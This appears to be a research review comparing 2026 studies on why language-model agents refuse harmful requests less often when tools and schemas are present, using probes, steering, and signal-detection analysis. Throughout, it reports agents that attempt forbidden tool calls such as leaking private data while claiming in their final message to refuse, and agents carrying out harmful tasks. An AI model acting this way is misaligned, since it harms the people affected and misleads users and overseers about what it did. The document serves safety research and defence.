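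Some of the browser agents apologised, said they couldn't help, and clicked the button anyway. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often this happens in six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. They built mock workplaces in six regulated fields, such as finance and law, with tools that returned invented private data. Each field had seven scenarios with requests for forbidden data or actions. Some requests were direct, and others included claims of special authority or an emergency. They used fixed rules, not a judge model, to determine whether a tool call was forbidden.

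Every scenario ran under three system prompts. The neutral one told the model to use its tools to help the user. The safety-reinforced one added that the model should check whether an action was authorised before calling a tool, and explain why if it couldn't comply. The third encouraged the model to call tools proactively. Even with the safety-reinforced prompt, Cartagena and Teixeira found 219 cases, about 5% of the runs, in which a model attempted a forbidden call but refused in its final message. All six models did this, and nearly half the cases were in the legal scenarios.

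The system prompt greatly affected how often the models attempted forbidden calls. The table shows the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden calls, first for all runs and then only for runs in which it called at least one tool.

| Model | All runs: neutral | All runs: safety-reinforced | Runs with a tool call: neutral | Runs with a tool call: safety-reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
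| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 24% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 11% | 15% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 15% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 14% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 14% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 11% | 15% |

Most of the improvement came from runs in which the model called no tools. For GPT-5.2, these rose from 22% of runs to 67%. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute such differences mainly to how readily a model uses tools, not to better safety reasoning. That may be too harsh, because calling no tool is often the right response to a forbidden request. Settling this would require knowing how often the same prompt stops models from using tools for legitimate requests.

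Encouraging tool use had the opposite effect on GPT-5.2, leaving only 16% of its runs free of forbidden calls. With this encouragement, it refused in its final message in 266 runs, but it had also attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). Claude had done so in 7% of the runs where it refused.

These cases don't clearly show that a model can recognise harm and act anyway, because Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the final message, which the model wrote after the tools had returned their data. The model might have requested some records, noticed that they were private, and then declined to pass them on. In that case, it recognised the harm only after making the call.

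Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) avoid this problem in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They gave seven open models a single tool that fetches a web page, along with a harmful request and the address of a relevant page. In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn, before it could see the page, so the refusal can't have been a reaction to the tool's output. But fetching a page does little harm in itself, and a model might reasonably look at a page while declining to help with the rest of the request.

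Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models produce text and tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly affected the text. The models' written reasoning offers some support for this. In 222 of the 254 runs where Claude attempted a forbidden call, a keyword search classed its reasoning as acknowledging the risk. In a separate run, Claude identified the attempt to manipulate it but continued, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls. However, nobody checked the keyword search against human labels. Cartagena and Teixeira also say that testing their hypothesis would require measurements inside the models.

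### Which part of the agent prompt matters

In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues made such measurements in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took 400 harmful requests from ToolSafety, a dataset of tool-use tasks, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each one as a benign request with the same scenario and tools. They used 70% of the pairs to compute directions and the rest to test them. They measured all activations at the last prompt token, so differences in how the requests end can't affect the scores directly.

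Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of the harmful requests in chat, but 3% when the same requests came with an agent's role description, instructions for using tools and the tool schemas.

Pan and colleagues call their direction a refusal direction, but they computed it by contrasting harmful with benign requests. It separated the two with an AUROC of 0.927 in chat but only 0.740 on agent prompts. A new direction computed from agent prompts reached 0.834. About half of the loss therefore comes from using the chat direction on agent prompts, and the other half remains even with a direction computed for the new format. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, the harmful and benign means are 2.1 standard deviations apart in chat, 0.9 apart on agent prompts with the chat direction, and 1.4 apart on agent prompts with the new direction.

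Activations at the last prompt token often follow the model's decision to refuse, so the drop in AUROC could simply reflect the drop in refusals. But the signal that remains is far too strong to come from refusals alone. Suppose that the 3% of harmful requests that Llama refused scored above every benign request, and that the other 97% were indistinguishable from benign ones. The AUROC would then be

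0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × 0.5 = 0.515

The measured values of 0.740 and 0.834 are much higher, so the activations must distinguish many harmful requests that the model carried out from benign ones. Some of this difference could reflect a tendency to refuse that was too weak to show in the output. The rewriting may also have left traces of Claude's style in the benign requests, which would make them easier to distinguish from the originals.

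To find out which part of the agent prompt weakened the signal, Pan and colleagues kept the chat direction fixed and added the parts one at a time. They also tested two variants of the tool descriptions. One turned each schema into plain text, keeping the tool's name, purpose and inputs but dropping the JSON punctuation, nesting, data types and markers for required fields. The other kept the schema but replaced its names and descriptions with pronounceable nonsense words. The first four rows of the table are cumulative.

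| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| With role description | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| With tool-use instructions | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| With tool schemas | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Schemas flattened into text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Schemas with nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |
| Chat with long harmless text | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |

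The schemas had the largest effect in every model. The average AUROC drop of 0.136 that Pan and colleagues report is between chat and the full agent prompt, so it also includes the effect of the instructions. Adding the schemas alone lowered the AUROC by 0.099 on average, and adding the instructions lowered it by 0.035.

Length explains little of the drop in Llama and Mistral, but perhaps a third of it in Qwen. The length control covers only the initial prompt. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) attributes weaker refusal in models that handle images partly to tool results accumulating after the request. Repeating the request and the image before the final answer restored some of the refusals, which wouldn't help if schemas were the only cause.

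Flattening the schemas brought the AUROC back to within 0.02 of its value before the tools were described. The nonsense words made little difference, so the structure of the schema seems to matter more than what it describes. But flattening changes several things at once. Pan and colleagues also report only AUROC for this comparison, which doesn't show how often an agent with flattened descriptions would refuse.

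Pan and colleagues suggest that training in tool use teaches models to associate schemas with taking action, and that this association weakens refusal. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect for harmless requests. In one example, the user asks about a PlayStation game, but the only available tool looks up Nintendo games. The tool is useless for this request, but the game's title and the user's region fit its input fields. On requests like this, five models called the wrong tool 10.5% to 41.9% of the time, and the rate reached 90.4% when more details could be filled in. With randomly chosen tools, the rate never exceeded 0.16%.

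So a schema doesn't automatically cause a call, and the request has to fit its fields. That makes the result with nonsense words harder to explain, because a request can't recognisably fit fields with meaningless names. If Pan and colleagues are right, a schema's appearance must weaken the harm signal even when the schema gives the model nothing sensible to do. Their result is also hard to reconcile with that of Kumar and colleagues, who found that adding tools to a chat barely changed refusal. This may be because the developers of the larger models they tested had included tool calls in safety training.

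### The schema direction

Pan and colleagues then measured how the activations move when a flattened description becomes a schema. For each request x in a class c, either harmful or benign, they subtracted the activation with flattened text from the activation with the schema, and averaged the differences:

R_c = average of [h_schema(x) − h_text(x)]

They call this the schema direction. In Llama, the schema direction for harmful requests had a negative cosine with the chat direction at every layer. Replacing text with a schema therefore lowered the harmful requests' scores. For benign requests, the cosine was negative in the earlier layers and positive in the later ones.

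The effect on the ranking depends on how differently the schema shifts the scores of harmful and benign requests. If r is the chat direction, the distance between the average harmful and benign scores changes by (R_harmful − R_benign) · r. Suppose harmful requests average 6 with flattened text and benign ones average 0. If the schema lowers the harmful average by 2 and raises the benign average by 1, the distance shrinks from 6 to 3, and the ranking probably gets worse. If it lowers both by 2, the ranking stays the same and only a fixed threshold fails, as in the invented JSON example.

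The later layers resemble the first case, in which harmful requests move towards benign ones. This fits the drop in AUROC but isn't separate evidence for it, because a lower AUROC already suggests that the averages moved closer together. The AUROC alone doesn't show which group moved, since it could also have fallen because benign requests started to look harmful.

The activations at the first generated token showed the same loss of separation. This is weaker evidence, because the model has already chosen its first token by then. An agent starting a tool call will have different activations from a chat model starting an apology, regardless of how each represents harm.

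Pan and colleagues tested for causation by subtracting the schema direction for harmful requests from Llama's activations at every step of its answer, leaving the agent prompt unchanged.

| Steering strength | Harmful tool call | Invalid output | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 45.0% | 7.5% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2.5% | 77.5% | 20.0% |
| 12 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

At strength 4, refusals rose more than ninefold and most outputs were still valid. At strength 8, harmful calls almost disappeared, but mainly because the model stopped producing usable output.

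The result at strength 4 shows that moving the activations this way can restore refusals, but not that the schema removed them by shifting the activations. Because the schema direction has a negative cosine with the chat direction, subtracting it adds some of the chat direction, and adding a refusal direction can make a model refuse almost anything. Pan and colleagues steered only on harmful requests, so the model might have refused benign ones just as often. A stronger test would remove the part of the schema direction that lies along the chat direction, then steer with the rest on both harmful and benign requests.

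In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues measured how steering affected benign requests, although they steered along a refusal direction instead of a schema direction. In Mistral-7B, steering at low strength reduced unsafe tool calls from 27% to 17% without reducing benign ones. But in both Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, steering strongly enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of benign ones.

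They also tested more directly whether a weakened signal causes the unsafe calls. The refusal score fell when tools were available in four of the five models, and lower scores predicted unsafe calls in all five. They then reset the score for each tool prompt to its value for the matching chat prompt. If the lower score were the main cause, most unsafe calls should have disappeared. In four of the models, only 13% to 34% disappeared, mostly because the model made no call. In Gemma-3-27B, 90% disappeared, but it had made few unsafe calls before the reset.

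This suggests that a weaker refusal signal is only part of the explanation, but the direction used may not have captured refusal well. It came from a layer more than 80% of the way through each model, a range Arditi and colleagues had avoided, and ablating the direction made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often in chat. If the direction doesn't control refusal, resetting the score along it probably wouldn't restore refusal.

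Nawal and colleagues steered seven models with a refusal direction computed from chat without tools and found a clear effect on tool calls in four of them. Compared with steering in a random direction, steering with the refusal direction reduced tool calls for harmful requests by 71 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B but increased them by 12 points in Qwen2.5-7B.

### Judging the request without the schema

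Pan and colleagues used their findings to design a safeguard called SafeKeep. Before the agent acts, the same model receives the request with flattened tool descriptions and judges whether carrying it out would be unsafe. If the answer is no, the request goes to the ordinary agent with its original schemas. If the answer is yes, SafeKeep blocks the tools and starts the reply with a short refusal that the model continues. The method needs no training or access to activations, so it also works with proprietary models.

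SafeKeep was tested on AgentHarm, using 176 harmful tasks and 176 similar benign ones. A comparison version asked the model for the same judgment but showed it the tool schemas. The average refusal rate for harmful tasks was 23.8% for unprotected agents, 45.0% with the comparison version and 70.6% with SafeKeep. SafeKeep also reduced the success rate of attacks hidden in tool results from 25.6% to 2.5%.

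Pan and colleagues also report accuracy over both kinds of task, which makes it possible to estimate the harm gap. If every mistake on a benign task is a refusal, then, in percentage points,

harm gap = 2 × accuracy − 100

because there are equally many harmful and benign tasks. The table gives the refusal rates and the estimated gaps.

| Model | Harmful refused: agent alone | Harmful refused: judge sees schemas | Harmful refused: SafeKeep | Harm gap: agent alone | Harm gap: judge sees schemas | Harm gap: SafeKeep |
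|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% | 6.2% | 72.2% | 4 | 6 | 59 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 36.9% | 73.3% | 10 | 34 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.3% | 70.5% | 79.5% | 40 | 57 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.6% | 66.4% | 57.4% | 33 | 23 | 44 |

Flattened descriptions improved the judgment in all four models, though the size of the average improvement depends heavily on Llama, and the difference was much smaller in Gemini. GPT-5.4-mini refused more harmful tasks when the judge saw schemas, but it also refused more benign ones. With schemas it handled only about 57% of benign tasks correctly, compared with 87% under SafeKeep, and its harm gap was smaller.

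Llama carried out nearly all of the harmful tasks as an agent but identified most of them as unsafe when SafeKeep prompted it to judge their safety. It therefore understood the requests well enough to recognise the harm, unlike a small model that can't read Base64. But the prompt also changed the task from making a tool call to answering yes or no. As with the direct questions in *False Sense of Security*, the model may have assessed the harm only because it was prompted to, so SafeKeep's success doesn't show that the ordinary agent had recognised the harm.

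Comparing the two judges removes this difficulty, because both faced the same question. Llama's refusal rate was 72.2% with flattened descriptions and 6.2% with schemas, so schemas can interfere even with answering a direct question about harm. Llama might have represented the harm less strongly, needed a stronger signal before answering yes, or started a tool call instead of answering. Recording the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for harmful and benign tasks would help separate these possibilities. If the probability of "yes" still ranked the harmful tasks above the benign ones, the schemas would mainly have shifted Llama's threshold for answering yes. Rodríguez and colleagues defend a similar account of refusal, in which harm stays readable when tools are present but the model needs more of it before it refuses.

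## Tool access and the threshold for refusal

A model may stop refusing when it gets tools because its harm signal is weaker, or because it needs a stronger signal before it refuses. Rodríguez and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They compared how often each model refused in chat and in tool use when the requests had similar harm scores.

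The requests come from *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that pairs each of 110 openly malicious tasks, in categories such as fraud and harassment, with a benign task on the same topic. One pair asks the model to order a forged passport and to report a lost passport to a consulate. Each task has four wordings, which either spell out the details or leave them open, and either include or omit a hint about which tool to call first. The tools are harmless imitations. Rodríguez and colleagues left out the wordings with hints when they compared refusal rates.

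### From plain chat to an order to call the tool

The five conditions used the same requests. In plain chat, the model had no tools and a final instruction told it to answer in prose. The second condition added a system prompt describing an autonomous agent, but no tools. The next two added the schemas of the task's own tools and seven general ones, such as a tool for sending email, but the final instruction still asked for prose. One of these kept the system prompt's advice to issue tool calls, which conflicts with the request for prose, and the other removed it. In the last condition, the final instruction told the model to carry out the task with its tools. The table shows how often the models refused the harmful requests.

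| Model | Plain chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools visible, advice removed | Tools visible, advice kept | Told to call the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
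| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

Refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points between plain chat and the condition that ordered the model to call the tool. The agent prompt alone made little difference. Making the tools visible accounted for 23% to 62% of the total fall when the system prompt didn't advise the model to call them, and for 35% to 88% when it did. Most of the shift in refusal-related activations had also occurred once the tools were visible, before the model was told to call one. Yu and colleagues couldn't have detected this because their design had no condition in which the model saw a tool but had to answer in prose.

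Kumar and colleagues found that dummy tools barely changed refusal in chat. Rodríguez and colleagues always included the functions that the harmful task needed, so the two results are compatible if tools affect refusal only when they suit the request.

The scoring method changed when tools were introduced. A judge model had decided whether each answer was a refusal, but with tools, a program checked whether the model had called one of the task's functions. A harmful answer in prose contains no call, so this rule would count it as a refusal even in conditions where the model was asked for prose. The true effect of making tools visible could therefore be larger than the table shows.

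Chat refusals are also hard to score. The tasks call for actions, and a chat model may decline a request, harmful or not, because it can't send an email. Rodríguez and colleagues didn't count an answer as a refusal if it cited only missing tools, but they counted refusals that gave no reason. Refusals without a reason made up more than two thirds of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmful requests in chat. The judge was also unreliable for Ministral, where a second judge agreed with it on only 27 of 40 answers.

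The main results cover a single exchange. When the models could work on a task over several turns, their refusal rates differed from the single-turn rates by an average of 6.3 percentage points, higher in some cases and lower in others. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception. It refused 7.5% of harmful requests in the single-turn test and 31.6% over several turns, so its fall in refusals, the largest in the table, may make it seem less likely to refuse as an agent than it is.

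### Reading harm in tool requests

Rodríguez and colleagues measured harm using the difference in mean activations between harmful and benign tasks. They computed one such direction for chat and another for tool use in which the model was instructed to call a tool, using activations at the last prompt token in the deepest layer they probed. The table shows how well each direction worked.

| Model | Cosine, chat and tool directions | AUROC, chat direction on chat | AUROC, chat direction on tool use | AUROC, tool direction on tool use |
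|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.943 | 0.896 | 0.868 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.61 | 0.944 | 0.913 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.947 | 0.809 | 0.892 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.26 | 0.937 | 0.894 | 0.887 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.47 | 0.930 | 0.867 | 0.820 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.25 | 0.911 | 0.825 | 0.890 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.22 | 0.917 | 0.879 | 0.892 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.71 | 0.811 | 0.758 | 0.735 |

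The representation of harmfulness in these models is invariant in the weakest sense. The chat direction had an AUROC of 0.758 to 0.913 on tool requests, and using both directions together changed the result by at most 0.02. So most of the information about harm remains in the tool format, and a direction found in chat can recover much of it.

How accurately harmfulness can be read from a model's internal representation does not predict how much its refusals fall. On tool requests, the tool direction separates harmful from harmless requests almost equally well in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B (AUROC 0.892 and 0.890), but refusal fell by 84 points in Llama and 16 in Gemma. If weaker recognition of harm were the main cause, refusal should have fallen by more similar amounts in the two models.

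These AUROCs may be somewhat too high. Rodríguez and colleagues always tested a direction on tasks they hadn't used to compute it, so a request's chat version couldn't help classify its tool version. But in their printed examples, two wordings of the same task, spreading a rumour that a company spies on its customers, have different identification numbers. If they divided the data by these numbers, they could have computed a direction from one wording and tested it on the other. This would affect both formats, so it matters less for comparing them.

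The evidence is against the stronger claim that the same direction represents harm in both formats. The cosine between the chat and tool directions was 0.22 to 0.71, compared with 0.94 to 0.99 between two estimates within a format. In most models the directions grew further apart in deeper layers, although they moved partway back together in the two Qwen models and the gap hardly changed in gpt-oss-20b. Some of the divergence in the last layers may arise because those layers also prepare the first word of the answer, which is ordinary text in the chat format and a tool call in the tool format.

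The cosine predicts behaviour no better than AUROC does. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B both have a cosine of 0.22, but refusal fell three times as much in Llama.

A smaller test with a different kind of harm gave similar results. Rodríguez and colleagues built 250 scenarios from PrivacyLens, a dataset about sharing personal information, and used the same system prompt in chat and tool use. The harmful requests asked the model to send someone a third party's private details. Qwen3-8B refused 86.4% of these requests in chat and none in tool use, yet its tool direction separated harmful from benign tool requests with an AUROC of 1.000. In gpt-oss-20b, refusal fell only from 34.0% to 29.6%, which could be due to chance. The high AUROCs may not show that the directions track harmfulness, because the benign requests explicitly asked for an update without private information, and a direction could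 respond to that wording.

### Neurons that contribute to the harm score

Two formats can have different directions even if the same parts of the model produce them, so Rodríguez and colleagues also compared individual neurons. Neurons are the units in the part of each layer that works on one token at a time. Each neuron j adds a fixed vector oⱼ to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation aⱼ. Its contribution to a harm score along r is

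sⱼ = aⱼ (oⱼ · r)

Suppose oⱼ · r is 0.5. If the neuron's average activation in chat is 4 for harmful requests and 1 for benign ones, the neuron adds 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.5 to the distance between the harmful and benign scores. If the averages in tool use are 2 and 1, it adds only 0.5. The vector and the direction are the same in both calculations, so any difference between formats comes from the activations.

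Rodríguez and colleagues ranked all neurons in four late layers by these contributions, using the same direction for both formats. Within a format, rankings from separate halves of the tasks correlated at 0.96 to 0.98 in every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the correlation was 0.72. Between chat and tool use, the correlation was only 0.11 to 0.45.

To test whether these differences have an effect, they selected the neurons that contributed more in tool use than in chat, and an equal number that contributed more in chat. They replaced each selected neuron's activation with its average for benign requests in the same format and measured how far the harm score fell at the last layer. They selected the neurons using half of the tasks and ran the test on the other half.

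Seven of the models are dense, meaning they use all their weights for every token. In all seven, ablating at least 800 of a format's own neurons lowered that format's harm score more than ablating the other format's neurons or a comparable random set. With 8,000 neurons, the drop was larger than with the other format's neurons by 0.31 to 1.58 standard deviations in tool use and 0.73 to 2.48 in chat. The pattern did not hold in gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its weights for each token.

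The result follows partly from how the neurons were selected, since removing the extra activation of a neuron chosen for raising the harm score in tool use will usually lower that score. The experiment also shows that the selection carries over to new tasks and that later layers don't cancel the effect. But it measured harm scores, not refusals, so it doesn't establish that the model uses different neurons to refuse in the two formats.

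The same experiment with attention heads gave no consistent result. In 8 of the 28 comparisons in dense models, ablating the other format's heads lowered the harm score more than ablating the format's own heads. Ablating random heads had a larger effect than ablating the selected ones in 6 of 28. Heads can partly compensate for one another, so this null result doesn't prove that both formats use the same heads, but the evidence for separate components comes only from neurons.

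### Refusal at equal harm scores

Rodríguez and colleagues plotted each model's refusal rate against the harm score and found that models refused tool requests less often than chat requests with similar scores. This is evidence against the remaining claim, that a given harm score leads to the same decision in every format. The difference was largest in the third of tasks with the lowest harm scores, where refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower in tool use. It was smaller in the highest third, though Llama-3.1-8B still refused few tool requests there.

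In tool use, the refusal rate rose steeply over a narrow range of scores, while in chat it was high at almost every score. The refusal threshold for tool use lay within the range of scores for harmful requests in all eight models, but the chat threshold lay below that range in five of them. In those five, no harmful chat request scored low enough for the refusal rate to fall to half, so the chat threshold is low, but its exact value is unknown.

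Tool requests also tended to have lower harm scores. In the dense models, 81% to 100% of tasks scored lower in tool use than in chat, by 0.69 to 1.25 standard deviations on average. The lower scores can't explain much of the fall in refusal, because the models refused chat requests that scored just as low.

The higher tool threshold also doesn't depend on the choice of scale. Subtracting each format's average would raise the tool scores, and therefore the tool threshold, relative to chat, which would widen the gap between the two thresholds.

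Rodríguez and colleagues also found that refusal of the same requests was generally more fragile in tool use than in chat, in that smaller changes to the prompt or the activations could stop the model from refusing.

### A check from benign refusals

Refusal rates can help to separate a weaker signal from a higher threshold even without activations. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) does this with signal detection theory, which treats each refusal as a report that the request is harmful. If H is the share of harmful requests refused and F the share of benign requests refused, then

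d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The first quantity, d′, measures how well refusals distinguish harmful from benign requests. The second, c, measures how much evidence the model needs before it refuses, and it is negative for a model that refuses readily.

Rodríguez and colleagues report benign refusals only for the conditions without tools. The benign refusal rates below for tool use are estimates based on the accuracy of Pan and colleagues' unprotected agents on AgentHarm, with every failure on a benign task again counted as a refusal. Two models appear in both studies.

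| Model and setting | Harmful refused | Benign refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 94.1% | 31.7% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, agent | 5.0% | 0.6% | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, chat | 97.1% | 38.6% | 2.2 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, agent | 11.3% | 1.7% | 0.9 | 1.7 |

Both quantities change, so these figures are evidence of a weaker signal as well as a higher threshold. A weaker signal alone could not have produced them. If Llama had lost all ability to tell harmful requests from benign ones and nothing else had changed, it would still have refused 31.7% of each, but its refusal rate for harmful requests fell far below that.

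These figures are rough because they combine two studies with different prompts and scoring, and because the agents' refusal rates on benign requests are based on only about one to three refusals out of 176. They probably also exaggerate the change in c. About two thirds of Llama's refusals of benign requests in chat included no reason, and some of those may have been due to missing tools. Such refusals would disappear once the model had tools, even if its threshold for refusal stayed the same. But low refusal rates on benign requests do seem normal for agents. Each of the seven models that Nawal and colleagues tested made a tool call for 95% to 100% of benign requests.

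### Whether tool formatting works against refusal

Pan and colleagues attributed the loss of refusal mainly to the schema's effect on the harm signal, while Rodríguez and colleagues attributed it mainly to the threshold. Their measurements on Llama-3.1-8B are nevertheless similar. The only other model whose activations both studies examined in this way is Qwen3-8B.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Pan and colleagues | Rodríguez and colleagues |
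|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused in chat | 58% | 94.1% |
| Harmful requests refused with tools | 3% | 9.6% |
| AUROC, chat direction on chat | 0.927 | 0.947 |
| AUROC, chat direction on tool use | 0.740 | 0.809 |
| AUROC, tool direction on tool use | 0.834 | 0.892 |

Both studies found that the harm signal is weaker with tools but still usable. The values in the first column may be lower because Pan and colleagues' benign requests were close rewrites of the harmful ones, which makes the two harder to separate. In AgentHarm, by contrast, people wrote the benign tasks to be clearly free of malicious intent.

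The real disagreement is about how tool formatting moves the activations. In Pan and colleagues' study, schemas moved harmful requests against the refusal direction, judged by cosines with random directions as the baseline. Rodríguez and colleagues found that the shift from chat to tool use was no larger along the harm direction than along random ones. For a direction u, they measured the shift as

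d(u) = |Δ · u| / s(u)

where Δ is the average change in activations between the formats and s(u) is the spread of activations along u within a format. In Llama-3.1-8B, the value was 0.70 for the harm direction and had a median of 1.57 for 400 random directions. Across the eight models, the harm direction fell between the 26th and 60th percentiles of the random ones.

These results can both be correct for the same shift. Suppose a change of format moves the activations by 10 units, and the movement has a cosine of −0.1 with the harm direction. The harm score then falls by 1. A random direction typically has a cosine of 0.013 with the movement, so the shift along it is about 0.13. Judged by cosines, the movement against harm is nearly eight times what chance would produce. But if activations have a spread of 1.4 along the harm direction and 0.1 along a typical random one, dividing each shift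 by its spread gives 0.7 for the harm direction and 1.3 for the random one. By this measure, the movement against harm is not unusually large.

Neither baseline is ideal. Real activations vary along relatively few directions, so any two real contrasts may have a larger cosine than random directions do. Dividing by the spread avoids this problem, but taking the absolute value discards the sign, even though nearly all tasks scored lower in tool use. A better comparison would use directions for properties unrelated to safety, such as the length or topic of the request.

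Pan and colleagues gave the model the same tools in both prompts and changed only how they described them, whereas Rodríguez and colleagues compared plain chat with a prompt that added an agent's role, schemas and an order to act. Adding all three at once changes the activations in many ways, which could hide a small shift specific to schemas.

An average shift also can't show whether harmful requests moved closer to benign ones, as they did in the later layers in Pan and colleagues' study. Rodríguez and colleagues' results are consistent with a modest movement of this kind. With a separate direction for each format, AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 lower for tool use than for chat in all eight models.

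Even if the shift isn't specific to harm, a drop of one standard deviation in the harm score could still affect refusal. The stronger evidence for the threshold explanation is that models refused low-scoring requests in chat but carried them out in tool use.

*Behavior Beyond Text* supports different explanations for different models. The cosine between the chat and tool directions was 0.74 to 0.80 in Qwen3-14B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-27B, where tools mainly weakened the signal along a shared direction. In Llama-3.1-70B it was 0.21, close to the 0.26 that Rodríguez and colleagues found for that model. Llama's score along the chat direction didn't fall when the model had tools, but the model made an unsafe call on 23% of the requests it had refused in chat, as would happen if its threshold for refusal were higher. However, the tool prompts in this study also mentioned the tools in the request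 itself, so the wording changed along with tool access.

### Recognition or an early decision

All these harm scores come from the last prompt token, where Zhao and colleagues found that the model mainly represents refusal. In the data of Rodríguez and colleagues, the cosine between the harm and refusal directions was 76% to 97% of the highest value that noise in the estimates allowed. *Behavior Beyond Text* reports cosines of 0.69 to 0.86. A score at this position may therefore measure how close the model is to refusing, as well as whether it recognises harm.

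If the score mostly follows the model's decision to refuse, the step in the tool-use plots is unsurprising. Requests that the model is about to refuse would score high and the rest low, and the "threshold" would be the boundary between the two outcomes. Rodríguez and colleagues chose the harm direction because most models refused too many chat requests for them to estimate a refusal direction in chat. They treat one direction as a stand-in for the other because the two nearly coincide, but that overlap also prevents the study from separating recognition of harm from the decision to refuse.

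The calculation used for Pan and colleagues' results also shows how much of the AUROC the model's refusal decisions could explain here. If a model refuses a share p of harmful tool requests and no benign ones, a score based only on whether the model refused has an AUROC of p + (1 − p)/2.

| Model | Harmful tool requests refused | AUROC from decisions alone | Measured AUROC, tool direction |
|---|---|---|---|
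| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.6% | 0.55 | 0.892 |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.5% | 0.65 | 0.921 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 67.3% | 0.84 | 0.892 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 78.0% | 0.89 | 0.890 |

For Gemma-4-12B, a score based only on whether the model refused would separate harmful from benign requests as well as the measured score does. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B it would do far worse, so their activations must distinguish many of the harmful requests they carried out from benign ones. Even for these two models, neither Rodríguez and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues can tell whether the activations reflect recognition of harm or a tendency to refuse that was too weak to produce a refusal.

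Reading the activations earlier might help separate harmfulness from refusal. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measured harm at the last instruction token and refusal at the last template token. The two readings were still correlated, so using different positions doesn't guarantee separate signals. Reading earlier also brings back the problem Chang and colleagues found, where the score mostly reflects the token that ends the instruction.

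Rodríguez and colleagues' prompts offer a way around that problem. The instruction to answer in prose or call a tool comes after the request, so the request ends with the same token in both formats. Tool schemas normally come earlier in the prompt. Activations at the end of the request could therefore reflect the presence of the tools but not the final instruction, which comes later. If adding the tools reduced refusal but left the harm score at that token unchanged, this would be much better evidence that the model detects the harm but doesn't refuse.

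### Reasoning modes and the origin of the gap

Rodríguez and colleagues switched off reasoning modes where they could. A reasoning model may decide whether to refuse only after writing many intermediate steps, and a score at the last prompt token would then come too early to show the decision. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that written reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, so results from models without reasoning may not carry over to the many current agents that reason before they act.

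Rodríguez and colleagues also list as limitations that the two formats were worded and scored differently, and that AgentHarm doesn't cover all the tools and tasks that real agents encounter. Their neuron-level explanation doesn't extend to mixture-of-experts models, although refusal also fell in one such model, gpt-oss-20b.

We don't know whether the higher threshold comes from pretraining, instruction tuning, safety training, training in tool use, or a combination of these. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found that an agent's prompt creates a strong default towards calling a tool when there is a task to do, and that requests for analysis activate features that suppress the call. If refusing a harmful task also requires overcoming this default, a harm signal strong enough to cause a refusal in chat could be too weak once tools are available.

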